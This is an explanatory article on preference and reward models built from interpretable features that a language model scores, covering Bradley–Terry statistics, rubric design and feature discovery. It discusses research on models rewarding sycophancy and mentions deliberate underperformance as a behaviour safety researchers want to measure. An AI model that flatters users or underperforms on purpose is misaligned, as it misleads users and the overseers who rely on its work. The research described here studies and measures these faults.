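# Using Language Models to Extract Interpretable Features for Preference and Reward Models

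## How a preference model is built from features that a language model scores

A preference model predicts which of two pieces of text a person will prefer. Chatbot developers rely on such models because nobody has written a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. A preference model serves as a reward model when developers use its predictions to select a language model's responses or to train the language model towards responses that score higher. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

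The usual preference model is a large neural network that takes in a response and outputs one number. In an alternative dating from 2023, researchers name some properties of a response in plain words, such as whether it is factually correct or gives enough detail. These properties are called features. A language model, called the extractor, grades each feature. The researchers then fit a small statistical model that combines the grades into a prediction, with a fitted weight for each feature that determines how much it counts. Such a model can be no better than its grades, and extractors make mistakes. The main question about the method is how consistent the grades are and how their errors affect everything fitted on top of them.

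### Preference data

Building a preference model starts with a large collection of paired responses and a record of which response someone chose in each pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a widely used set from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers asked a model for help or gave it instructions in open-ended conversations, and at each step chose the more helpful response. For a separate set, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response. Later collections are much larger. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a set of 40 million pairs that people and language models labelled together, 26 million of which were curated.

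Each pair carries very little information. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer one response on a five- or eight-point scale, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that most developers discard the strength and keep only which response was preferred. It also warns that the chosen response need not be correct, since it was only preferred to the one shown next to it and both may have been wrong. The label also doesn't record the annotator's reason. An annotator who picked the longer answer may have valued its accuracy or tone, or may just have been impressed by its length.

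### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Give each item a positive strength p. The probability that A beats B is then p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e raised to a score s, which lets scores run from minus infinity to plus infinity, the formula becomes

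P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the formula's assumptions about people. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. (A normal distribution gives a slightly different model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.) Under these assumptions, all disagreement is noise around a single shared value,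 so they do not fit very well when two groups of users want different things from a chatbot.

In practice, a response in preference data also typically has too few comparisons to be scored from its record of wins. It usually appears in only one, and a new response has appeared in none, so the score has to come from the text itself. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, has enough comparisons to estimate each model's strength directly from its wins. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons when its operators described it, or over 26,000 comparisons per model.

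Sports statisticians have the same problem with new teams, and Sun and colleagues trace one solution to Springall in 1973, who made the score a weighted sum of measured characteristics. The Bradley–Terry model then reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two sides' characteristics. Preference models built from scored features use Springall's method, but a language model measures the characteristics. Most of the field instead trained neural networks to compute the score directly.

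### The black-box reward model

A black-box reward model starts as a language model. Developers attach a small extra layer that converts the network's final internal state into a single number, then train the network on the labelled pairs. For each pair the training loss is

−log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

with the probability taken from the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is near zero when the chosen response is far ahead and grows as the rejected one overtakes it. Nobody tells the network what to look for. It can use anything in the text that helps to predict the choices, including things that no annotator would defend as a reason.

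Because a reward model outputs a single number, finding out what it uses takes experiments. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments in *One Bias After Another* on five reward models, several of them at or near the top of the public rankings. For school mathematics problems, they prepared a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a correct answer padded to 477 words on average. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often with or without the padding. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but did well when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and scored correct answers lower when they were wordy. All five models also preferred a wrong answer on its own to the same answer with a hedge in front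 of it.

Such faults are also hard to correct. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length, hedging and answer position by subtracting directions from the network's internal activations, but the same method did not work well on sycophancy (agreeing with users because they want agreement) or a preference for particular models' writing styles. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) offers an explanation for why correcting one bias at a time gives disappointing results. The irrelevant properties that a reward model picks up tend to correlate with each other and with real quality, so a penalty on length can push training towards sycophancy or a confident tone instead. It also cites a finding by Bu and colleagues that two methods of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

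### The compositional preference model

The approach by named features originates with Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They drew 20,000 examples from each of two public datasets, one of them Anthropic's, and wrote a list of thirteen features by hand:

- helpfulness, specificity, understanding of the user's intent, factuality, relevance and enough detail
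- ease of understanding and readability
- bias, repetitiveness, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider the user's individual preferences

Response length, which a computer can count directly, brought the number of features to fourteen. The helpfulness feature is an odd one to include because both datasets consist of choices about helpfulness. To score it, the extractor answers the same question as the annotators, so part of the final prediction is an ordinary machine judgment of overall quality.

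Each feature has its own prompt, built from a shared template. The prompt first describes the task, which is to judge whether an AI assistant's reply in a conversation with a human has a given property. It then defines scores of 1 and 10, includes the conversation and the reply, and ends with the instruction "Answer by outputting a number from 1 to 10 (and nothing else)." Only the property and the definitions of 1 and 10 change between features. For factuality, these are "is factually correct", "egregiously incorrect" and "fully correct". The prompt doesn't define a fact, describe what a 4 looks like, or specify how to score replies that make no factual claim, so the extractor has to supply these details.

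The scale is reversed for features named after faults. On "biased", 1 means very biased and 10 means not biased at all, and a high score on "fail-to-consider-context" means that the reply did take the context into account. A score of 10 is therefore good on every feature, which makes the weights easier to read. But the extractor must judge whether a reply "is biased or one-sided" and then give a low number if it is, which a weaker model might well get wrong.

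Go and colleagues tried two extractors, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the much smaller open model Flan-T5-XL, and turned off all randomness in their output. For each dataset, each extractor graded both responses in 20,000 pairs, using 13 prompts per response, for a total of 520,000 gradings.

The rest is textbook statistics. The researchers standardised each feature: they subtracted its average over the training data and divided by its standard deviation, so that 0 means an average response and 1 means one standard deviation above. Without this step a feature whose grades happened to spread widely would get a deceptively small weight. Next they subtracted the second response's scores from the first's, feature by feature, and fitted a logistic regression that predicts the human choice from the differences:

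P(A preferred to B) = logistic( w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₄d₁₄ )

Here d₁ is the difference on the first feature and w₁ is its weight. They added a penalty on large weights to reduce the regression's reliance on features that matter little, and chose the penalty's strength by cross-validation (fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest). The score of a single response is the weighted sum of its standardised feature scores.

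This is again the Bradley–Terry model, with a weighted sum in place of the network's output. In tests by Go and colleagues, this compositional model outperformed a black-box model made by training all three billion parameters of Flan-T5-XL on the preference labels. The compositional model's feature extractor also has billions of parameters, but the preference labels are used only to set fourteen numbers.

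### A worked prediction

One published example uses a question from Anthropic's data about what a person can create with Java programming. The first reply explains in one sentence that Java is a programming language designed to create applications that run on a computer, and the second is the single word "Robots". Go and colleagues printed GPT-3.5's standardised scores for both replies on five of the features and listed the fitted weights elsewhere, so a reader can redo the calculation by hand.

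| Feature | Sentence | "Robots" | Difference | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Considers context | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

The products add up to about 0.93, and the logistic function of 0.93 is about 0.72. The model gives the sentence a 72% chance of being the preferred reply.

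The 72% figure is incomplete because the paper does not give the scores on the other nine features. It is the model's prediction only if the two replies tie on all nine, which they surely do not, since one of the features is length. The weights on these features are fairly small, between −0.056 and 0.101, but the effects of nine features could add up.

Even so, the table shows how much each feature contributes to the total, which a black-box score would hide. The replies differ most on context, but context adds only 0.10 because its weight is tiny. Helpfulness adds more, although the replies differ on it by less than a third as much. Factuality contributes nearly half of the total. Each weight also gives the feature's effect on the odds of being preferred. With the other features held fixed, one standard deviation more helpfulness multiplies those odds by e^0.246, or about 1.28.

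### Errors in the scores

The standardised scores can be turned back into marks out of ten. The factuality scores printed in the paper run from −0.851 to 1.690 and differ by multiples of about 0.282. That range is nine steps, the same as from 1 to 10, so GPT-3.5 gave the sentence 10 for factuality and gave "Robots" 2.

People do program robots in Java, so the one-word reply is true and should not score close to "egregiously incorrect" on factuality. The extractor most likely marked it down for being curt. Another example in the paper supports this explanation, though two cases prove little. The reply "angel", to a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, got the lowest possible mark for factuality. If the Java replies had tied on factuality, the sum would drop to 0.51 and the prediction to 62%.

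*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies standard terms from measurement theory in the social sciences to language models that act as judges. A score is valid if it measures the property it is named after, so a factuality score that partly tracks brevity has a validity problem. Systematic error depends on something else about the response, such as its length. Scoring more responses does not average it out, and a regression will build it into the weights.

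Random error is error unrelated to anything else about the response, as when an extractor gives the same reply a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error, and researchers estimate it from how closely repeated scorings agree. High agreement does not guarantee validity, since an extractor can give "Robots" a 2 every time. It can also result from switching off randomness, as Go and colleagues did. An identical prompt should then return an identical score, but that doesn't show how much the score would change if someone reworded the question.

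Reliability figures depend on the responses as well as on the judge. When the responses barely differ in quality, even small errors make up a large share of the variation. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) found that one common reliability statistic was 0.52 both for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong and for the error-free answer key.

### Why researchers want named features

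With scored features, people name a property first, and the extractor then looks for it in the text. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reverse this order in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They split a network's internal activations into thousands of components, then have a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it.

Researchers give three reasons for preferring a model built from named features to a black box, and the first is that people can inspect it. Go and colleagues describe their method as replacing a hard question ("is this text preferable?") with easier ones, such as whether the text is easy to read, which an extractor can answer more dependably and a person can check. People can also see the weights. If a fitted model rewards sycophancy, and sycophancy is among its features, the fault shows up as a positive weight. With a black box, somebody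 has to suspect the fault first and then construct test pairs to expose it, as Fein and colleagues did. The transparency may be only partial, however. Zhang and colleagues object that in earlier reward models with several named dimensions, each dimension was itself opaque. The same objection applies here, since we can see that factuality contributed 0.42 to the Java prediction but not why GPT-3.5 gave it a score of 2.

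The second reason is control. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, point out that changing the priorities of an ordinary reward model generally requires collecting new judgements, which is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more in 2026. With named features, the developer can change a weight instead. Somebody building a tutoring assistant might raise the weight on helping the student learn and lower the weight on doing what the student asked, without changing the others. The features Gaebler and colleagues use are more detailed than the one-line descriptions of 2023. Each is a rubric item with a definition, a scale and grading instructions. The added detail matters for control because raising a weight is only useful if the score measures what the developer thinks it measures.

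The third reason is resistance to label bias, a consistent gap between the recorded preferences and the judgements the model should learn. For example, a firm that trains a hiring model on its past decisions will teach the model the prejudices in those decisions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, propose to limit the effect of such bias by giving the model only features that experts have defined and that are relevant to the quality being judged. The model then cannot directly learn a prejudice that none of the features can express.

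For example, one of Gaebler and colleagues' rubric items for language model responses measures whether a response treats comparable people differently because of sex or other demographic traits, but it does not record who gains. Suppose the annotators favour career advice that follows gender stereotypes. A regression can reward or penalise differential treatment, but no weight on this item can favour stereotyped advice over advice that reverses the stereotype. As Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, the model could still learn the bias through another feature that correlates with stereotyped advice, so preventing it depends on the whole list of features.

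One drawback is that the regression cannot distinguish a prejudice from a good reason that the feature list omits. If annotators rightly prefer the funnier of two toasts and no feature measures humour, the fitted model will treat their choice as noise.

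## Choosing features from expertise and written principles

A regression can only weigh the features it is given, so whoever lists those features decides which explanations of people's choices the model can include. Many researchers write the list before looking at those choices. The alternative is to search the preference data for properties that set the chosen responses apart, but such a search picks up bad reasons for choosing a response as readily as good ones. Writing the list in advance keeps researchers from adding a feature just because it predicts well, but it also limits the list to features they thought of.

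Go and colleagues used their own judgement to choose features, aiming for a set diverse enough to cover what makes a text preferable, with little overlap. Other researchers have started from a brainstorm, a company's safety policy, an admissions office's scoring guide, or a constitution (a published statement of how a model should behave).

### Testing guesses about what people prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human choices reward sycophancy. They had Anthropic's model Claude 2 suggest possible features, merged those with nearly the same meaning, and kept 24. The list included truthfulness, relevance and sound logic, but also humour, optimism, politeness, assertiveness and how advanced the vocabulary was. For 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4 then judged which response had more of each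 property, or whether the two were about equal, giving a score of +1, −1 or 0. This avoids the problem of an extractor using a ten-point scale inconsistently, but it doesn't record how large the difference was.

The logistic regression fitted to these scores assumed at the outset that each feature was as likely to hurt a response as to help it. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter black-box preference model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, although assertiveness was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. With everything else equal, more of any one feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, so the annotators were not simply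 rewarding agreement.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, chose ten types of error as their features. They took most of the list from an earlier study in which crowdworkers and experts had justified their ratings of model outputs, but dropped factors they considered too subjective, such as ease of understanding (which Go and colleagues kept). They also drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation, which discourage repetition and falsehood, and on complaints that arise when companies deploy these models, such as needless refusals. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each error was present in 900 outputs, and a different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by their own standards.

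Six of the ten errors lowered the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request had much smaller effects. The other four errors, which included harmful content and bad grammar, showed no effect. Each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs, and with so few examples the regression can't establish that people don't mind them.

The crowdworkers also had trouble telling different types of error apart. When Hosking and colleagues showed them an output that the same model had written for a different prompt, the workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although changing the prompt cannot affect either. In another experiment, hidden instructions made the models write more or less assertively. Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found in their own careful annotation,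 and they missed more when the text was assertive.

Few people would name assertiveness if asked what they want from a chatbot, and none of the ten errors covers it. But if a list contains only qualities that people endorse, an annotator's preference for confident prose will affect the weight of another feature, probably factuality. So it makes sense to also include features that the developer does not want to reward.

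### A safety policy as yes-or-no questions

Companies often have a written policy before they have any preference data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI turned such a policy into features. They criticised ordinary labelling because annotators fill gaps in their instructions with personal taste. In one experiment, some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Correcting such mistakes often means collecting or labelling data again.

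The example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It sorts requests into those the model should refuse briefly, those it should refuse with more care (someone who asks for methods of self-harm should get an empathetic apology), and those it should answer. The researchers broke this policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, that it states that the model cannot comply, or that it criticises the user's request or morals.

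Rules then rank the possible combinations. In a simplified version for requests that call for a brief refusal, a polite refusal ranks highest, followed by a judgemental refusal and then any response that complies. For a harmless request, a response that fails to comply ranks last. A single weight on compliance could not work for both cases, so the researchers used separate lists, with 20 features for brief refusals, 23 for careful ones and 18 for requests that the model should answer.

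The grader answers yes or no to each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature. The researchers also multiply these probabilities to get features for whole ranks. Suppose the grader gives a 90% chance that a response refuses, 20% that it is judgemental and 5% that it complies. Under the simplified rules, the ideal rank gets 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, the middle rank 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.171, and the bottom rank 0.05. Dividing each by their total gives 76%, 19% and 6%. Multiplying treats the propositions as independent, which is a rough assumption. But it allows a feature to express "refuses and is not judgemental", which a sum of separate scores cannot do.

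Mu and colleagues preferred narrow questions because, in their experience, language models are more accurate when they check for something specific, such as an apology, than when they rate a response against an entire policy. The researchers labelled the propositions by hand for 518 model-written responses and adjusted the grading prompts against those labels. The largest grader was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than random guessing. These figures compare graders of different sizes, so they do not test whether narrow questions improve accuracy. Even the higher figure is probably a little too high, because it was measured on the same responses used to adjust the prompts.

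### Four requirements for a rubric

A safety policy covers a small part of what an assistant does. Gaebler and colleagues wanted a rubric for general behaviour and set four requirements for it: coverage, coherence, monotonicity and judgeability.

Coverage means that the rubric as a whole includes a broad range of the behaviours that matter for reward. If a rubric scored political argument but not accuracy or clarity, a developer who raised the weight on conservative arguments might also make responses less accurate, and none of the scores would show this.

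Coherence means that each item captures one well-defined behaviour. OpenAI's proposition "helpful" arguably fails because it covers both completeness and accuracy, so a developer who sees a "no" can't tell which was missing. An item for political balance in Gaebler and colleagues' own rubric also failed, because a response that argues both sides of gun control at length is balanced, and so is one that declines to argue either. The researchers replaced it with two items that measure how fully a response develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, respectively. If each ran from 0 to 4, the two responses would score (4, 4) and (0, 0), and a developer could weight each side separately.

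One drawback of the split is that a weighted sum with equal weights gives a one-sided response at (4, 0) the same total as an even-handed one at (2, 2). The two items can reward argument on either side, but rewarding balance would require an extra feature, such as the smaller of the two scores.

Features should be monotonic, meaning that a higher score consistently indicates more of the specified behaviour, so that a change in a feature's weight has a clear meaning. A feedback scale that runs from too soft to too harsh fails this requirement because good feedback sits in the middle. A positive weight would push a model towards harshness and a negative one towards flattery, and no weight would favour the middle. Gaebler and colleagues therefore score excessive harshness and excessive softness as separate faults.

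Judgeability means that a grader can score an item consistently from the information available. The researchers left out deliberate underperformance because one poor response does not show whether the model could have done better. As a result, the items do not cover a behaviour that safety researchers very much want to measure. Judgeability also requires instructions for cases where the behaviour could not arise. For example, a plain factual answer should not lose marks for failing to criticise the user's work when the user has not shown any.

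### From the constitution to 329 items

Gaebler and colleagues drew their rubric items from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026. They gave the full document to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and told it to divide the text among several copies of itself. Each copy looked for specific behaviours that the constitution encourages or discourages, and wrote a rubric item for each. Every item quotes the passage it comes from and describes each level of its scale.

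One item, "Firm under seemingly compelling arguments", concerns users who try to argue the model into crossing one of its absolute limits. A response scores 0 if it stays firm, even if it admits that the argument is interesting or that it has no immediate answer. It scores 1 if it wavers, for example by suggesting that a stronger argument might work, and 2 if it crosses the limit or comes close. A response also scores 0 if the user made no such argument, so the score doesn't distinguish a firm response from one that was never tested. This matters little in comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because either all of them faced the same argument or none did.

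The first draft then went through several rounds of revision. Besides splitting items, the researchers had a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, repeatedly score a fixed set of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. An item needed revision if the model found the behaviour in a response on one pass but not on the next, or if its severity scores for the same response kept changing. Since consistent scores can still be wrong, separate editor agents, also language models, read some of the responses to check whether the scores matched the intended behaviour. The agents then rewrote definitions, levels and notes.

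Each rewritten item had to pass a test on responses that the editors had not used. Its scores had to be consistent, and the average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses had to keep the same direction as before. The second check uses human preferences, which were supposed to come in only after the rubric was written. The rubric is therefore not wholly independent of the preference data, though the influence is probably small because the check affected the wording of items more than the selection of behaviours.

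The resulting rubric had 329 items, about 25 times as many as the thirteen properties that Go and colleagues wrote by hand. The items fall into eight families and 50 subsections. Around 60% of them concern avoiding harm or being helpful because the constitution discusses those topics at most length, so a document with different emphases would have produced a different rubric.

### Cutting the list to 89 active items

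Scoring 329 items on every response is expensive, and many of them hardly ever apply. People who want feedback on a poem rarely try to argue a model out of its absolute limits. Gaebler and colleagues kept an item if its scores varied enough in at least one of their four test settings: political questions, harmful requests, feedback on a piece of work, and job recommendations. They measured the variation by entropy,

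H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of responses that receive a given score and the sum runs over all the scores that occur. If every response gets 0, the entropy is 0 bits. If half get 0 and half get 1, it is 1 bit.

The cutoff is the entropy of a yes-or-no item that is "yes" for 10% of responses. That is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.47 bits. An item that was "yes" for 5% of responses would fall below the cutoff, at 0.29 bits. Items with more levels can pass with fewer positive scores. For example, if 92% of responses got 0 and the rest were split evenly among 1, 2, 3 and 4, the entropy would be 0.56 bits. The researchers also kept every item whose weight they planned to change in their experiments, whatever its entropy, and ended up with 89 items.

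Entropy measures how much an item's scores vary, but not why. An item that the grader scores almost at random will easily pass an entropy filter, while one for a disastrous behaviour that appears in 1% of responses will fail, because its entropy is only about 0.08 bits. Dropping the rare item makes good statistical sense, since the rare errors in Hosking and colleagues' data show how little a regression can reveal about something that hardly ever occurs. But a reward model without the item has no direct way to penalise the behaviour when it does appear. A developer who cares about the behaviour should keep the item and set its weight by hand.

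The active set is also specific to the four settings, so someone building a tutoring assistant would need to select again from the 329.

### Items that need a second response

A single response rarely contains enough evidence to distinguish sycophancy from sincere agreement. Gaebler and colleagues' first sycophancy item was based on signs such as praise, but some poems deserve praise, and penalizing it could teach a model to withhold praise that is deserved. Sharma and colleagues had asked GPT-4 which response agreed better with the user's beliefs, which measures agreement whether or not the user is right. Their regression could control for truthfulness, but only as well as GPT-4 could judge it.

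The relevant baseline is the answer the model would have given a user who had expressed no opinion, so Gaebler and colleagues had the grader obtain it. The grader rewrites the conversation without the user's opinion and keeps everything relevant to the task, including an exact copy of any essay or proof the user pasted in. It may not reverse the opinion. The grader then gets a new reply from the model under evaluation and compares its substance with that of the original reply, ignoring tone, length and wording.

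Suppose a model rates a proof 3 out of 5 when the user mentions disliking it, but 5 when given a neutral version of the prompt. The rating moved toward the user's opinion, so the response gets a positive score for sycophancy. If the rating had moved the other way, the response would have scored on a separate item called "performative independence". Without that separate item, a penalty on sycophancy might teach a model to contradict people.

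Discrimination needs the same treatment, because a low rating for a female job candidate may reflect her qualifications. The researchers borrow their test from the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, under which the question is whether an otherwise identical man would have received the same rating. The grader removes names, pronouns and other demographic details irrelevant to the task, gets a new reply, and scores how much the advice changed, from 0 for no meaningful difference to 4 for a completely different answer.

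Only three of the 89 active items work this way, and they are awkward to use. Two replies from the same model can differ by chance. The grader's instructions rely on averaging over many comparisons to handle this, but a reward model has to score individual responses, so chance differences affect its scores. The sycophancy levels also overlap. Level 2 covers cases where "a rating moves", and level 3 covers cases where the overall verdict or rating differs, so the change from 5 to 3 fits both.

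These items also describe the behaviour of a model more than the text of a response. The same feedback could count as sycophantic from one model and sincere from another, depending on what each would have said to a neutral user. The method is therefore poorly suited to ready-made preference data, where the model that wrote the responses may be unknown or no longer available. Gaebler and colleagues entered zero on all three items for responses that came with an existing dataset of harmful requests.

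### The admissions rubric

Experts can supply knowledge that isn't in any published document. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff of a large master's programme in public policy, where officers score each application from 4 to 20. The officers already had a scoring guide that breaks the total into categories and describes what earns each number of points. For each type of document in an application, the researchers used the guide to identify the information officers were supposed to consider, and wrote a measure for it. A language model then extracted the measures from the applications.

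A guide records only part of what experienced people do. The researchers also watched officers evaluate applications and took part in committee discussions. When a preliminary model's score differed sharply from an officer's, they went back to ask what relevant information they had missed, and repeated this over several rounds. The final rubric has 396 measures:

- 335 from transcripts, such as grades in microeconomics or second-semester calculus
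- 39 from recommendation letters, such as the strength of the endorsement and whether the recommender was a suitable choice
- 14 from essays, such as clarity and whether the applicant answered the question
- 8 from resumes, such as seniority and time spent in different sectors

Most of the rubric's measures are facts that the extractor can read directly from a transcript, which is much easier than deciding whether a response wavered under argument. The rubric is therefore less ambitious than the total number of measures suggests.

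Isley and colleagues say that this process took substantial time and expertise, but give no figures for hours or money. They expect better models to take over some of the work, but warn that automation could remove the discussion among decision-makers about which factors should count. That discussion matters because when an officer's score differs sharply from the model's, someone has to decide whether the officer noticed something relevant that belongs in the rubric or was prejudiced.

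Gaebler and colleagues, by comparison, use language models for most of the drafting and testing, and they suggest that their procedure would work on other companies' published specifications. It still depends on the human work that Anthropic had already done in writing the constitution.

### Breadth, overlap and omissions

Broad features keep the list short, but a large weight on one as broad as "helpfulness" explains very little. Narrow features are easier to grade and argue about, but a list needs many more of them, and a response can do well on each one and still be tedious to read. Sharma and colleagues' list deals with this by including some broad qualities, such as "engaging" and "well written", alongside specific ones. That seems a sensible compromise as long as nobody mistakes the weight on a broad feature for an explanation.

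Overlap between features harms the explanation more than the prediction. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not each weight separately. Sharma and colleagues had a mild form of this problem with their questions about agreement with beliefs the user had stated and beliefs the user had only implied. When the estimate of one weight was high, the other tended to be low, with a correlation of about −0.3, the strongest such correlation between any two features. They judged the separate weights unreliable and reported a combined effect.

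Gaebler and colleagues accept a good deal of overlap between items. To make a model more helpful, they raise four weights together, on items such as "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "brilliant-friend engagement". This works, but no single weight in their model can be read as the value of helpfulness.

Omissions are harder to deal with because nothing in the fitted model reveals them, and features that correlate with a missing feature can stand in for it. In an example from Isley and colleagues, if women applying to the programme have done more public service than men, and the list leaves public service out, any feature that carries information about gender becomes a useful substitute. The model can then end up treating men and women differently even if the officers' scores were fair. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to raise its score may also change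 in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

Researchers can at least test how sensitive their results are to missing features. When Sharma and colleagues removed features and refitted the regression, individual effects shifted but the overall pattern held. This only tests the loss of features they had already thought of. Isley and colleagues fitted models on random subsets of their 811 inputs, which comprise the 396 measures, other application data and markers for missing information. Measured gender bias stayed near zero even with 81 inputs, but the applicants those models selected had lower scores from the admissions officers than those selected using all 811.

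## Finding features in the preference data

Researchers can use an algorithm to search preference data for features that nobody has thought to test. Given a few responses, a language model can easily list dozens of candidates. The methods differ mainly in how they decide which candidates to keep. Some keep the features that best describe the responses, regardless of which ones people chose, while others keep the features that best reproduce people's choices, including any bias in those choices.

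### Features that describe the responses

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) treats a feature as a statement that is either true or false of a text. GPT-4o compares each text with five others picked at random and proposes five candidate features that set it apart. Many candidates repeat each other in different words, so an embedding model converts each one into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar numbers for similar meanings. A clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, and the researchers keep one randomly chosen feature from each group. GPT-4o then checks the remaining features against the texts, and the researchers drop any feature that is true of fewer than 5% of the texts.

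The final selection depends on how well the features help another model, Llama 3.1 8B, reconstruct the texts. The model receives the list of features that are true of a text and predicts the text word by word. Its perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The algorithm starts with no features and adds whichever one gives the lowest average perplexity. It repeats this until it has as many features as the researchers want or no remaining feature lowers the perplexity.

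This objective rewards features that make a reply's words easier to predict, regardless of the reply's quality. Knowing that a reply is a recipe makes nearly every word easier to predict, but knowing that it is correct helps much less, because a recipe with the wrong oven temperature is otherwise the same. The method therefore probably favours subject, format and tone over correctness.

Bravansky and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and SHP, a set of Reddit comments ranked by votes, both of which Go and colleagues had used. They took 1,000 preferred responses from each and extracted 50 features. GPT-4 then scored responses from 1 to 10 on each feature, and the regression excluded features whose scores hardly varied. To measure win rates, they used the fitted model to pick the best of several replies from a small language model, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare it with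 one of the others.

| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 written by hand | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| Top 5 found | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Top 14 found | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Top 50 found | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

Fourteen hand-written features were 3.4 points more accurate on HH-RLHF than fourteen features found in the data, and about as accurate on SHP. Fifty found features nearly closed the gap on HH-RLHF and were two points more accurate than the hand-written list on SHP. The hand-written list's broad helpfulness feature may explain some of its lead.

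Win rates did not rise with more features. On SHP they fell from 68.5% with 14 features to 55% with 50, even though accuracy improved, so the model that better predicted Reddit votes picked replies that GPT-4 Turbo preferred less often. Reddit users and language models may judge replies by different criteria. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit's choices on academic and legal advice only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The larger model may also have fitted noise. When Bravansky and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the SHP data, the pair with only five features gave the most consistent scores.

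Drawing features from preferred responses can also miss traits that annotators dislike. If annotators nearly always reject insulting replies, insults will be rare among the preferred responses and may not reach the 5% threshold. The preference model would then have no feature for insults, even though they are among the traits annotators most clearly dislike.

### Features that describe the difference between two responses

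In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using both responses in each pair. They compute an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each response and subtract one embedding from the other. The result captures a good deal about how the responses differ, but a reader can't interpret any of the numbers.

To get something readable, they train a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that compresses its input into a few active components and then rebuilds the input from them. Here it learns 32 fixed directions, v₁ to v₃₂, and approximates the difference for each pair as

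e_A − e_B ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

with only about four of the z values different from zero. Training minimises the error in this approximation. Because the network can use so few directions at a time, it does best with directions that match differences that recur across many pairs, such as one response using bullet points and the other plain paragraphs. A positive z means that response A has more of the property, and a negative z means that B does. Zhang and colleagues needed thousands of components to describe a reward model's internal activations, but Movva and colleagues found that going much beyond 32 mostly produced near-duplicates.

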